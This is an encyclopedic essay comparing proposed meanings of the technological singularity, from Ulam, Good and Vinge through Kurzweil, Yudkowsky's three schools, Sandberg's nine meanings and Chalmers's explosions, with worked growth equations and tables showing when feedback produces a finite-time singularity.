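# Kinds of technological singularity proposed since Kurzweil

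## Kurzweil's singularity as the standard of comparison

A technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technology, above all machine intelligence, changes human life so fast or so deeply that it breaks with the past. The American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which put the event at around 2045. Other writers have since proposed their own singularities, building on Kurzweil's version or disputing it. Some reserve the word for one mechanism or one kind of growth curve. Others divide the event by area of life, so that the economy, the law and the environment each have their own singularity.

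### The word before Kurzweil

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) used the word in this sense in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. This is one sentence in a long memoir, and it does not make clear which man chose the word. It concerns the pace of change in general and does not mention thinking machines.

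In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended. Nobody did, but that does little to weaken his argument. The weak point is an unstated premise that each round of redesign brings a gain large enough to keep the next round going.

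Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined Good's machine to Ulam's word. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, quoted both men and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge superhuman intelligence was the essence of the matter. He saw four ways to get it:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that wake up together with their users
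- interfaces so intimate that the person using one counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030. He said science-fiction writers had been the first to feel the effect, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it soon.

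### Kurzweil's definition and his law

Kurzweil adopted Vinge's term and, according to *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026), added the twist that people would merge with the machines. Vinge had already listed intimate human-computer interfaces as one route to the singularity, and even thought them an easier route than pure AI, but Kurzweil made the merger part of the definition.

Kurzweil's definition of the singularity became more specific over time. *The Singularity and Human Destiny*, by Tucker, introduces a 2006 magazine article that Kurzweil drew from *The Singularity Is Near*. In that article, he defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and far-reaching that it alters human existence irreversibly. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, it is the event in which people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud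 and gain millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. A reader could accept the earlier claim about the speed of technological change without accepting the later one about human minds, or the reverse.

He bases both expectations on the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolving systems, including technology, improve exponentially because each stage helps to build the next.

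1. An evolving system develops a better way to store and handle information. DNA was one, brains were another, and writing and computers came later.
2. The next stage of evolution works with the new method and so moves faster. Kurzweil compares brains, which grew by about a cubic inch every 100,000 years, with digital computing, which doubles in power per dollar about every sixteen months.
3. Inside computing the pattern repeats on a smaller scale, because each advance makes the next one easier to design.
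4. When one technology reaches its physical limits, another replaces it. Kurzweil told Science Friday, a radio programme, that computing had kept to the same curve for 81 years while engineers moved from relays to transistors to integrated circuits.
5. Cheap computing speeds up genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and AI, and progress in each helps the others.

The record of computing prices is good evidence of how those prices have changed, but it does not show that a new technology must appear whenever an old one reaches its limits, or that cheaper computing leads to cures or molecular robots at anything like the same rate. Critics also dispute the milestones Kurzweil uses to extend the pattern back through evolution. Kurzweil is confident enough in the pattern to fit the whole history of the universe to it, in six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains,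 technology, the merger of technology with human thought, and the spread of intelligence through the cosmos. He writes that humanity is at the end of the fourth.

### 2029 and 2045

The first of Kurzweil's two dates is 2029, for human-level AI. Since 1999 he has predicted that by then a machine will pass a valid Turing test, meaning that judges who question it and some humans by text cannot tell which is the machine. He thinks passing would show that AI has mastered language and common sense, and he has bet on the outcome with Mitch Kapor under stricter rules than usual. He also expects that the machine will have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because solving any mathematical problem instantly would give it away. AI's abilities are already plainly uneven in this way. In October 2026, Kahn reports, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems in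 mathematics.

The second date marks the merger. Kurzweil expects that during the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to the cloud. By then, he predicts, the nonbiological part of a mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 the gain will be many millions. These figures fit his sixteen-month doubling time, because a further factor of a thousand takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years. He is assuming that adding computing power to a brain expands the mind.

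Both dates have stayed where they were through the 2024 book and after. The steps around them have moved:

- In the article in Tucker's collection, Kurzweil expected the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025, a few years before human-level AI. In a lecture of October 2025, which MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) describes, molecule-sized robots that enter the brain through the capillaries were still a matter for the 2030s. AI has overtaken them.
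- In 2006 he expected society to feel the full effects of the genetic revolution by 2020, with disease virtually eliminated and life radically longer. That did not happen. In the 2025 lecture he forecast "longevity escape velocity" by roughly 2032, meaning that medical progress gives back a full year of life for each year a person lives. He repeated the date in 2026, and Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, found scientists intrigued but far from convinced.
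- He once thought that scans of the human brain would supply much of the design for AI. In the 2024 book he credits the breakthroughs to new algorithms and big data, though he still likens deep learning to the neocortex.

Kurzweil's record on AI itself is strong. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he recalled that a Stanford conference on his 1999 forecast put human-level AI about a hundred years away. AI experts surveyed in 2018 expected it around 2060, and by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029, the year he had predicted. He is now among the more cautious forecasters. In an undated interview quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said that 2026 would bring many things reminiscent of general AI but that they would not convince people.

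There is much less evidence for the merger. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a brain–computer interface start-up. Its device would use nanoparticles taken in through the nose instead of surgery (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). The device is still in development and is a long way from a neocortex in the cloud.

### Why exponential growth never reaches infinity

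In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined, such as where it divides by zero. Kurzweil uses the word as a metaphor and says explicitly that exponential growth does not imply infinity. Suppose one dollar buys one unit of computing in 2005 and, following his figures, the amount doubles every sixteen months. After eighteen years the dollar buys about 11,500 units, close to the 11,200-fold gain he reports. By 2045, after thirty doublings, it buys about 1.07 billion units, and by 2085 about 1.15 billion billion. The amount keeps growing but is finite at every date.

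To reach infinity on a definite date, growth has to follow a different rule. For example, each doubling could take half as long as the one before, with the first taking sixteen months, the next eight and the next four.

| Months elapsed | A doubling every 16 months | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 28 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 30 | 3.7 | 16 |
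| 31 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 32 | 4 | no finite value |

If successive doublings take 16, 8, 4, 2 months and so on, the times add up to 32 months, with infinitely many doublings before that point. This is a finite-time singularity. No physical quantity could follow such a rule to the end, so the rule must fail by that date.

Kurzweil's curve never reaches infinity at a finite date, though he has sometimes written as if it did. In 2006 he said that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress, at the speed of the year 2000, in fourteen years, and then the same again in seven. If those intervals kept halving, progress would become infinite in 2028. But he was assuming a rate of progress that doubles every decade, which gives intervals of about 12.5 years, then 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4. These shrink ever more slowly, and their sum grows without limit. His singularity is a claim about history, that by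 the middle of this century life will have become incomprehensible to people as they are now, and so it needs historical evidence.

### Four claims in one

Kurzweil uses the word "singularity" to cover at least four claims. He predicts that technology will keep accelerating at a steady exponential rate, that AI will become superintelligent (far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task), that people will merge with it, and that daily life will change beyond recognition. His 2006 predictions for daily life included almost any product on demand, an end to poverty and pollution, downloadable skills, and stored copies of the self.

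The people who commented on his article in Tucker's collection immediately judged these ideas separately. John Smart, who studies accelerating change, accepted the acceleration but doubted the upgraded humans. He thought biology was too frail and slow to exceed its natural limits, and suspected that by the time people could improve it, they would find machines more interesting. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, expected superintelligence sooner than Kurzweil did and by a different method. He thought programs would learn for themselves one or two decades before anyone could scan a brain neuron by neuron, and that they might do so without the human values Kurzweil hoped a brain-like design would carry over. Twenty years later, Hall's order of events looks more accurate. The sociologist Richard Eckersley asked why anyone should want the result, arguing that health and happiness come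 from relationships and engagement with the world. In his surveys, only a fifth to a quarter of young people believed in technical fixes of this sort.

The merger also faces a philosophical objection. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Kurzweil describes joining with AI as one more case of people expanding how they think, which is how he defines being human. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that after enough changes "the person who remains may not even be you". If she is right, people might not survive the merger even if the engineering succeeded completely.

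### Five questions for any singularity

Later writers keep some of these claims and drop others, so comparing their proposals requires answering the same questions about each one: what changes, what drives the change, where the threshold lies, why it is hard to foresee what comes after the threshold, and what would count against the proposal.

For Kurzweil, the singularity changes the human mind, and with it bodies, work and lifespans. Ever cheaper computing drives these changes. Self-improving machines appear in his account of the 2030s, but as part of a trend that began before the transistor, whereas Good's argument starts only once such a machine exists.

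The threshold is harder to pin down, because an exponential curve has no point where it turns steep. It multiplies by the same factor in every equal interval, and the apparent bend moves when someone rescales the axes. Kurzweil wrote of the "knee of the curve" in 2006 and of its sharply steepening part in 2024, but he has to define the threshold by something other than the curve's shape. In 2006 he compared machines with brains, at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second for one person and 10<sup>26</sup> for all of humanity, and expected machines to be vastly ahead by the mid-2040s. Since 2024 his threshold has been a millionfold increase in intelligence through merging human minds with AI.

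Whether the singularity has already happened depends on the definition. Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in August 2026 that the world had entered it on January 1. Kahn recounts that Stripe had seen a surge of new businesses, with incorporations through one of its products more than doubling. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun during 2026. He cited Vinge's meaning of the term, in which AI speeds up science until people struggle to keep pace. Under the definition in Kurzweil's 2024 book, these claims are premature because nobody yet thinks with neurons in the cloud.

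Vinge thought that what follows the singularity was beyond human understanding because a greater mind differs from a human one in more than speed. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would produce any human insight. Kurzweil agrees that people cannot grasp the change with their present intelligence, but he expects them to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as it comes. He also describes the result at some length, including the bodies people will change at will in the 2040s, which seems inconsistent with calling it incomprehensible. He has been even less consistent about control. He wrote in 2006 that superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled, and told BBC Science Focus that 2045 is the point "where we no longer have control of AI". But MIT SHASS reports that in his 2025 lecture he assured his audience that people are not doomed to fail at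 controlling the risks.

Vinge gave a clear sign that would show the singularity was not coming. If machines could not take over the design work, hardware performance would level off early in the 2000s and the runaway would never start. Kurzweil's law is harder to disprove because it allows a new technology to continue the curve after an old one stalls and sets no limit on the wait, so a decade without growth could be explained as a pause. His dated forecasts are easier to test. The bet with Kapor will be settled in 2029, and Kurzweil expects that by about 2032 people who look after their health will gain a year of remaining life for every year they live. If the longevity forecast fails, that would weaken his claim about how daily life will change but not his forecast about AI. If the 2030s end without a working link between the neocortex and the cloud, the singularity as Kurzweil now defines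 it will be in serious doubt, no matter how intelligent machines have become.

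## Three schools and nine meanings of the word

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), a writer on AI, replied on a mailing list that he did not see the problem. He had come to see it by 2007, when he wrote about the singularity for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a group that works on the risks of advanced AI. He sorted talk of the singularity into three schools and said it annoyed him when people mashed them into "Singularity paste".

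### Yudkowsky's three schools

Each school has a core claim, which is fairly modest, and a strong claim, which goes a good deal further.

The accelerating change school holds that change speeds up because technology helps to produce more technology. People therefore underestimate future change when they expect about as much as they have already lived through. The school's strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky named Kurzweil and John Smart as advocates, and listed Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, with a question mark.

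The event horizon school is named after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that technology will soon improve on those brains through AI or brain–computer interfaces. The school holds that the resulting future will differ in kind from the present and be far stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. A person would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it will do, just as a person has to play at the level of the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

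The intelligence explosion school follows Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself a member. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. For example, people with brain–computer interfaces would probably use their improved minds to design better interfaces. In the strong version of the claim, the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If 100 improvements lead to 90 more, and those to 81, the process dies out after about 900 further improvements. If they lead to 110, and those to 121, it continues until something outside stops it. In the strong version, progress also moves at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. The speed is a separate assumption, since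 a self-sustaining chain reaction can still be slow.

Yudkowsky observed that the strong claims tend to conflict, while the three core claims support one another. If technology is accelerating, smarter-than-human minds will come sooner. Those minds will then speed technology up further, and people will find it harder to picture the world they make.

He illustrates the conflict with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose a forecaster extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. If the strong event horizon claim is true, the forecast is worthless, because it requires guessing what a smarter mind will do. If the strong intelligence explosion claim is true, the forecast greatly underestimates progress, because designers who think at the speed of transistors will not need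 two years for each doubling.

The example leaves out one pair, the strong horizon and the strong explosion. These two claims also conflict if "unpredictable" means unpredictable in every respect, because "self-improving machines will surge to superintelligence" is a prediction about what lies beyond the horizon. The chess example suggests a looser reading, since a spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still expect it to win.

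Vinge, the only advocate listed for the event horizon, had already moved towards the looser reading. Answering critics in 1998, he reduced his singularity to the claims that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that this would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He could imagine a superhuman with extraordinarily good intuition whose conscious part was not much deeper than a person's. He also thought that if the transition came slowly, speculating about such minds would be a matter of life and death, which makes little sense if nobody can know anything about them.

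### When a definition is not a thesis

Yudkowsky had come across many other definitions and rejected most of them because they lacked separate premises and conclusions, which he considered necessary for a school of thought or even a thesis. His example was the FAQ of the Extropians, a movement that hoped to overcome human limits through technology. The FAQ had used "singularity" to mean an inflection point, the moment when technology advances fastest, after which progress slows. Yudkowsky asked what made this an interesting moment in history apart from its definition, and what followed from it.

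The test works well against the FAQ's bare sentence but less well against the idea behind it, because the missing argument is easy to supply. If the universe holds only a finite number of useful facts, and the remaining ones get harder to find as the easy ones run out, knowledge will grow along an S-shaped curve, fastest halfway to the ceiling and more slowly from then on. This argument has a disputable premise and a testable consequence. In one attempt to test it, D. J. LePoire sorted discoveries in physics by subfield and put the midpoint at 1925, which would mean the singularity in physics happened about a century ago.

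### Sandberg's nine meanings

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine meanings of the term in the literature. He thought the confusion did harm. Some critics wanted to drop the term, and others dismissed the subject as unphysical because they assumed that any technological singularity must involve a mathematical infinity.

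| | Meaning | What happens | Proponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Gary Flake |
| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
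| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates a smarter-than-human mind | Singularity Institute |
| E | Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vernor Vinge |
| F | Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organization | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen |
| G | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West |
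| H | Inflection point | Growth along an S-curve passes from speeding up to slowing down | Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis |
| I | Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date | Few, if any |

The physicist Frank Tipler comes closest to believing in meaning I. He imagined an infinite store of information at the end of a collapsing universe, but even he proposed nothing after it. The Singularity Institute, listed under D, is the former name of Yudkowsky's organization, so he and his employer appear on different lines.

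Sandberg considered A, C (leading to superintelligence) and E the three main groupings and credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing them first, in 1998. They are Yudkowsky's three schools, which LessWrong, a discussion site he founded, still uses to introduce the subject.

Sandberg added two distinctions that apply across the nine meanings. A singularity can be local, when one machine or a small group pulls ahead, or global, when the whole economy changes. It can also be fast or slow, and he distinguished the timescales of computers, hardware development, human life and history. Two people who both expect an intelligence explosion can still disagree about most practical questions if one expects it inside a single laboratory over a weekend and the other expects it across the world economy over forty years.

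### Which meanings go together

Several of the meanings imply others, though usually in only one direction. C is a case of B in which the technology that improves itself is intelligence. B can hold without C, as when machine tools make better machine tools without any increase in intelligence. An intelligence explosion that continues past the human level also produces D, but superintelligence could arrive without an explosion. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, machine ability rises at a constant rate from a very low start and attracts little notice for a long time. It then passes quickly through the narrow range of human ability, so observers would experience a sudden jump even though the rate of improvement had not changed.

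Meanings A and H are hard to tell apart until the curve starts to bend, because growth towards a ceiling looks almost exponential in its early stages. People can therefore see either one in the same record of the past. Modis collected turning points in the history of the universe, estimated how much each had added to its complexity, and found that an S-curve fitted best, with the present about halfway along. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade. Modis objected to Kurzweil's method and to treating the data as independent. The events are so few, and were chosen after the fact, that neither curve deserves much confidence.

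The meanings that conflict outright are mostly about how acceleration ends. Under H it eases off, under G it breaks down in a crisis, and under I it continues without easing until the date it becomes infinite. These cannot all be true of the same quantity, such as world population or computing per dollar. But I and G are closer than they look. Sornette uses equations that reach infinity at a definite date, as in I, but he reads the date as a warning that an abrupt change of regime will happen before then, as in G.

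*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) calls a singularity weak if machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and strong if machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. It argues that a strong singularity would bring every other kind with it. This is correct for thresholds, because a quantity approaching infinity passes every finite level, including the human one. It is wrong for the inflection point, which requires growth to slow, because growth in a strong singularity never does. The paper also avoids the word's ambiguity by choosing the strong singularity, the one meaning that hardly anyone believes will happen.

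E, the prediction horizon, differs from the other meanings because it concerns the forecaster. Whether such a horizon exists depends on what people know and how well they reason, as well as on what the machines do. It can therefore accompany almost any of the other meanings, and it can recede as forecasters learn more. It is incompatible only with claims to foresee in detail what lies beyond it, such as Kurzweil's account of life in the 2040s.

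These distinctions affect what counts as evidence. Sandberg pointed out that historical growth data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because fitting a curve to the past assumes that the singularity belongs to a process already under way. Eighty years of falling computing prices are evidence for A, but not for the claim that a machine able to redesign itself would set off a runaway. In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) suggested watching progress in AI and brain emulation instead, since minds that can be copied cheaply would make extremely rapid growth likely.

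### Explosions of intelligence, speed and competition

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), reserved the word "singularity" for a moderate sense, in which machines design more intelligent machines through Good's loop. He set aside a loose sense, which covers any rapid change with unpredictable results, and a strict sense, in which speed and intelligence both become infinite. He also separated two processes that people often confuse. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last. In a speed explosion, the machines may only get faster, but each generation arrives sooner because faster machines design it.

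The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had set out the speed argument in 1985. If processing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers themselves run on the processors, each doubling takes half as long as the last. This produces a finite-time singularity after four years. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. Vinge's speeded-up dog thinks faster without getting smarter, and machines could get smarter with every generation but still take two years to build the next.

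Gains in speed and intelligence are much more powerful together. In Chalmers's example, each machine needs two subjective years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten generations, the machines are 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent, and slightly less than four years have passed. Without the gain in speed, ten generations take twenty years. The example assumes a scale on which "10 per cent more intelligent" is meaningful, and Chalmers adopts such a scale only to simplify the argument.

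*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that intelligence reaches infinity only if the generation times add up to a finite total while the gains add up without limit. If every generation takes equally long, intelligence stays finite at every date, however large the gains. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinite version, but his argument requires only the weaker premise that human thought is far below the physical limits.

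*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) argues that if everything in a simulated society sped up equally, its members would notice no difference. Outsiders would see the society accelerate but would soon be unable to follow it. Because perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, they might end up watching a strange physical process with no sign of intelligence in it. They could measure a speed explosion for a while, but an intelligence explosion could pass the point where any human observer could confirm it.

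*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) adds a "competition explosion" to the intelligence and speed explosions that Chalmers described in 2010. It finds the idea in Vinge's 1993 essay, which argued that superhuman machines would bring such great advantages that people would do whatever it took to build them first. Intelligence and speed could grow without much human help, whereas competition is a reason for people to keep building. It therefore fits better in Chalmers's argument among what he calls defeaters, which could stop capable designers from going ahead: disasters, active prevention and disinclination. Competition makes disinclination less likely, because a laboratory that holds back expects another to continue, but it doesn't show that the next machine will be smarter than the last.

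### Smart's six types and a formula

John Smart, the advocate of accelerating change, gave a much broader list in a talk at Stanford in May 2003. Peter Chou, in *Understanding the Singularity*, took notes and recorded six types:

- mathematical, where equations lead to infinities
- physical, such as the discontinuity when a substance changes phase
- cosmological, including black holes and the Big Bang
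- computational, which treats the universe as a computing system
- developmental, a convergent process of accelerating change
- technological, the arrival of effective machine consciousness, which he expected around 2060

Most of these are uses of the word in other sciences, so the list is more useful for tracing the metaphors than for classifying possible futures. Smart did subdivide the technological singularity, calling it an amalgam of at least seven concepts. Three of them, human-competitive AI, discontinuity and unknowability, correspond roughly to Sandberg's D, F and E. The other four describe a developmental process that is convergent, hierarchical, instantaneous and reproductive.

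Smart was inconsistent about whether humans could understand what follows the singularity. His earlier essay *What is the Singularity?* (2001) defined the event as the point where technological change becomes "effectively instantaneous" for present-day humans, and rejected the view that what followed must be incomprehensible to them. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that biological humans would not be able to understand the computer-driven world meaningfully unless they became something more than human. Apart from that exception, this is close to Vinge's view.

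Smart and Sandberg each distinguished several meanings of the word, while Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, looked for what the meanings had in common. He concluded that every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration means faster growth in some quantity. Discontinuity means a turning point in history, whether it takes hours or decades, which Eden compares to the event horizon of a black hole. Superintelligence means minds too capable for IQ scores to measure usefully.

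The formula overstates how much these writers agree. "Acceleration" covers Good's intelligence, Kurzweil's computations per dollar and Hanson's economic growth, so two writers can both satisfy it without agreeing on anything measurable. The formula also leaves out the feedback loop, which is the whole mechanism of the intelligence explosion. Discontinuity is a poor fit for Kurzweil, who expects people to adapt as they move along a curve with no natural break. It also excludes the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason to think the next step "any more important than" earlier leaps in complexity. Eden counts Chaisson as a critic of singularity hypotheses, but it would be as reasonable to say that the two disagree about how large a break has to be to be called a singularity.

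### One event or several?

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats many of the definitions as compatible, each stressing a different aspect of similar phenomena. This is true of much of Sandberg's list, because the entries cover different things. B and C name a cause, A describes the shape of a curve, D and F describe a result, and E is about what people can foresee. If an AI system designed its successors for two years, technology sped up, the last successor was far more capable than any human, and nobody outside the project could tell what it would do next, then A, B, C, D and E would all apply to the same event.

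Other entries describe different events. West's crisis comes from cities whose growth requires innovations at ever shorter intervals, and it could happen without superhuman machines. An S-curve in computing could reach its midpoint and flatten before anyone built a superintelligence. Hanson's economic history contains several past singularities in sense F, including the shifts from hunting to farming and from farming to industry.

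People who say the singularity has already begun are therefore often right in one sense of the word and wrong in another. Jack Clark's claim that it began in 2026, for instance, uses the word in sense A, with a mild form of E. Evidence that science has sped up could confirm his claim without showing that machines had started a self-sustaining loop.

Kurzweil's own singularity is the most surprising gap in both main lists. Yudkowsky and Sandberg file him under accelerating change, which suits his law, but his 2024 definition is about people merging with machines, and the nine meanings don't list that separately. Fisher and Severini include the merger among the most consequential theories, in place of Yudkowsky's accelerating change. Eden goes further and distinguishes a singularity in which machines become superintelligent from one in which humans do. He calls the machine scenario one of the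 greatest threats to human existence and the human one its most magnificent transcendence. That contrast is too neat, since enhanced people could be dangerous and machines could be helpful. But he is right to separate the two, because either kind of superintelligence could arrive without the other.

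## Growth equations that do and do not produce a singularity

Accelerating change, the inflection point and infinite progress are all claims about growth, so an equation can distinguish them more precisely than a definition can. The outcome depends mainly on how strongly the growing quantity contributes to its own growth.

### One exponent, several futures

Let X be the stock of technical knowledge. Sandberg compares growth models by means of a simple equation:

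X′ = gX<sup>φ</sup>

Here X′ is the amount added per year, g sets the speed of growth, and φ (phi) is the strength of the feedback. If φ is 0, the existing stock has no effect and the same amount is added every year. If φ is 1, doubling the stock doubles the yearly gain, so growth is exponential. If φ is 2, doubling the stock quadruples the yearly gain.

Suppose g is 0.02 and X starts at 1, so that growth begins at 2 per cent a year whatever φ is. For φ = 1 the solution is e<sup>gt</sup>. For any other value it is

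X(t) = [1 + (1 − φ)gt]<sup>1/(1 − φ)</sup>

| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 49 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 | infinite |
| 99 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 | – |
| 100 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite | – |

When φ is above 1, the expression in square brackets falls to zero at t = 1/[g(φ − 1)], and the formula then requires division by zero. The doubling times show why. With φ = 1, every doubling takes 34.7 years. With φ = 2, the first takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the whole series fits into 50 years. With φ = 1.5, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, and the total is still finite. With φ = 0.5, the doublings get longer, from 41 years to 59 and upwards.

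Sandberg's most solid finding was that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth, but this may take a long time. At φ = 1.1 the curve becomes infinite in year 500, and at φ = 1.01 in year 5,000. After a century, the φ = 1.1 curve has reached 9.3 and the exponential 7.4, a gap that rough historical data could easily hide. Growth becomes infinite in finite time only when φ is above 1, and it is hard to tell from the historical record whether the world meets that condition.

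The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen tried to settle the value of φ by principle. They required that knowledge never become infinite at a finite date, which rules out φ above 1, and that it shrink to zero only in the infinite past. The second condition rules out φ below 1, because knowledge would then reach zero at a finite past date, as the φ = 0.5 curve does a hundred years before the start. This leaves only φ = 1. Sandberg objected that a highly simplified model need not hold for all of time, and he seems to be right. An exponent of exactly 1 would also be an odd coincidence.

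### Kurzweil's law as equations

Kurzweil put the law of accelerating returns into equations in 2001. He let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of technology, and supposed that each drives the other:

V = c<sub>1</sub>W and W′ = c<sub>2</sub>V

Substituting one into the other gives W′ = c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>W, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then added a second source of growth. The resources that society spends on computing, N, also rise exponentially, at some rate k, and they multiply the effect of knowledge:

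W′ = c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>e<sup>kt</sup>W

To solve this, divide both sides by W, so that the left side becomes the rate of change of ln W, and add up from time zero. If W starts at 1, the result is

W = exp[(c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub>/k)(e<sup>kt</sup> − 1)]

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially. With c<sub>1</sub>c<sub>2</sub> and k both at 0.02, knowledge grows at 2 per cent a year at first, about 15 per cent after a century and 109 per cent after two. The stock reaches about 595 in year 100 and 1.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> in year 200, but W remains finite at every date because e<sup>kt</sup> does.

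That result depends on what determines N. Kurzweil made it rise with time alone, and Sandberg could not see why. A richer and more knowledgeable economy would presumably spend more on computing. If N grew as the square root of W, for instance, the equation would become W′ = 0.02W<sup>1.5</sup>, and W would reach infinity in year 100. Kurzweil includes this feedback when he states the law in words, writing that society deploys greater resources towards a process as the process becomes more effective, but he leaves it out of his equations.

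Sandberg overstated the case when he went on to say that any positive feedback from W to N would bring back the finite-time singularity, as examples from his own survey show. If X′ = (1 + ln X)X, the feedback is positive but very weak, and the solution is another double exponential, exp(e<sup>t</sup> − 1). If the logarithm is squared, giving X′ = (1 + ln<sup>2</sup> X)X, the solution is exp(tan t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. The border between finite and infinite growth therefore lies just above φ = 1, where logarithmic factors determine whether there is a singularity.

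Kurzweil deliberately chose an equation that stays finite, in an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had modelled Vinge's idea by assuming that knowledge speeds up computers exponentially and that computers then produce the knowledge, X′ = e<sup>X</sup>, which soon becomes infinite. He decided that this was far too optimistic, but found that several weaker assumptions also gave a singularity. Kurzweil replied that he could find no theoretical reason for an exponent above 1, though he could justify a logarithmic factor. He reasoned that doubling the number of people on the internet doubles the number served, but the network's value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size, which gives n log n in all. He also thought infinite information so unlikely that it counted against any faster growth. Unlike his argument about how knowledge is used, this objection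 only rules out the end of a faster curve, which could still be accurate for decades before then.

### Growth that levels off

The logistic equation builds in a ceiling, K:

X′ = r(K − X)X

The factor (K − X) is nearly K at first and shrinks towards zero as X approaches the ceiling K, which produces the S-curve. For anyone who holds that the singularity is an inflection point, it is just the moment when X reaches half of K.

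With a ceiling of 100 and early growth of about 2 per cent a year, X reaches 6.9 after a century, against 7.4 for the pure exponential. The midpoint comes in year 230. By then X is adding 0.5 a year, its maximum, but its growth rate has long been falling and is down to 1 per cent. If the ceiling is 1,000 instead, X reaches 7.3 in year 100 and the midpoint moves to year 345. A difference of about 6 per cent in X at year 100 thus corresponds to a difference of more than a century in the date of the "singularity", so early records are a poor guide to the midpoint.

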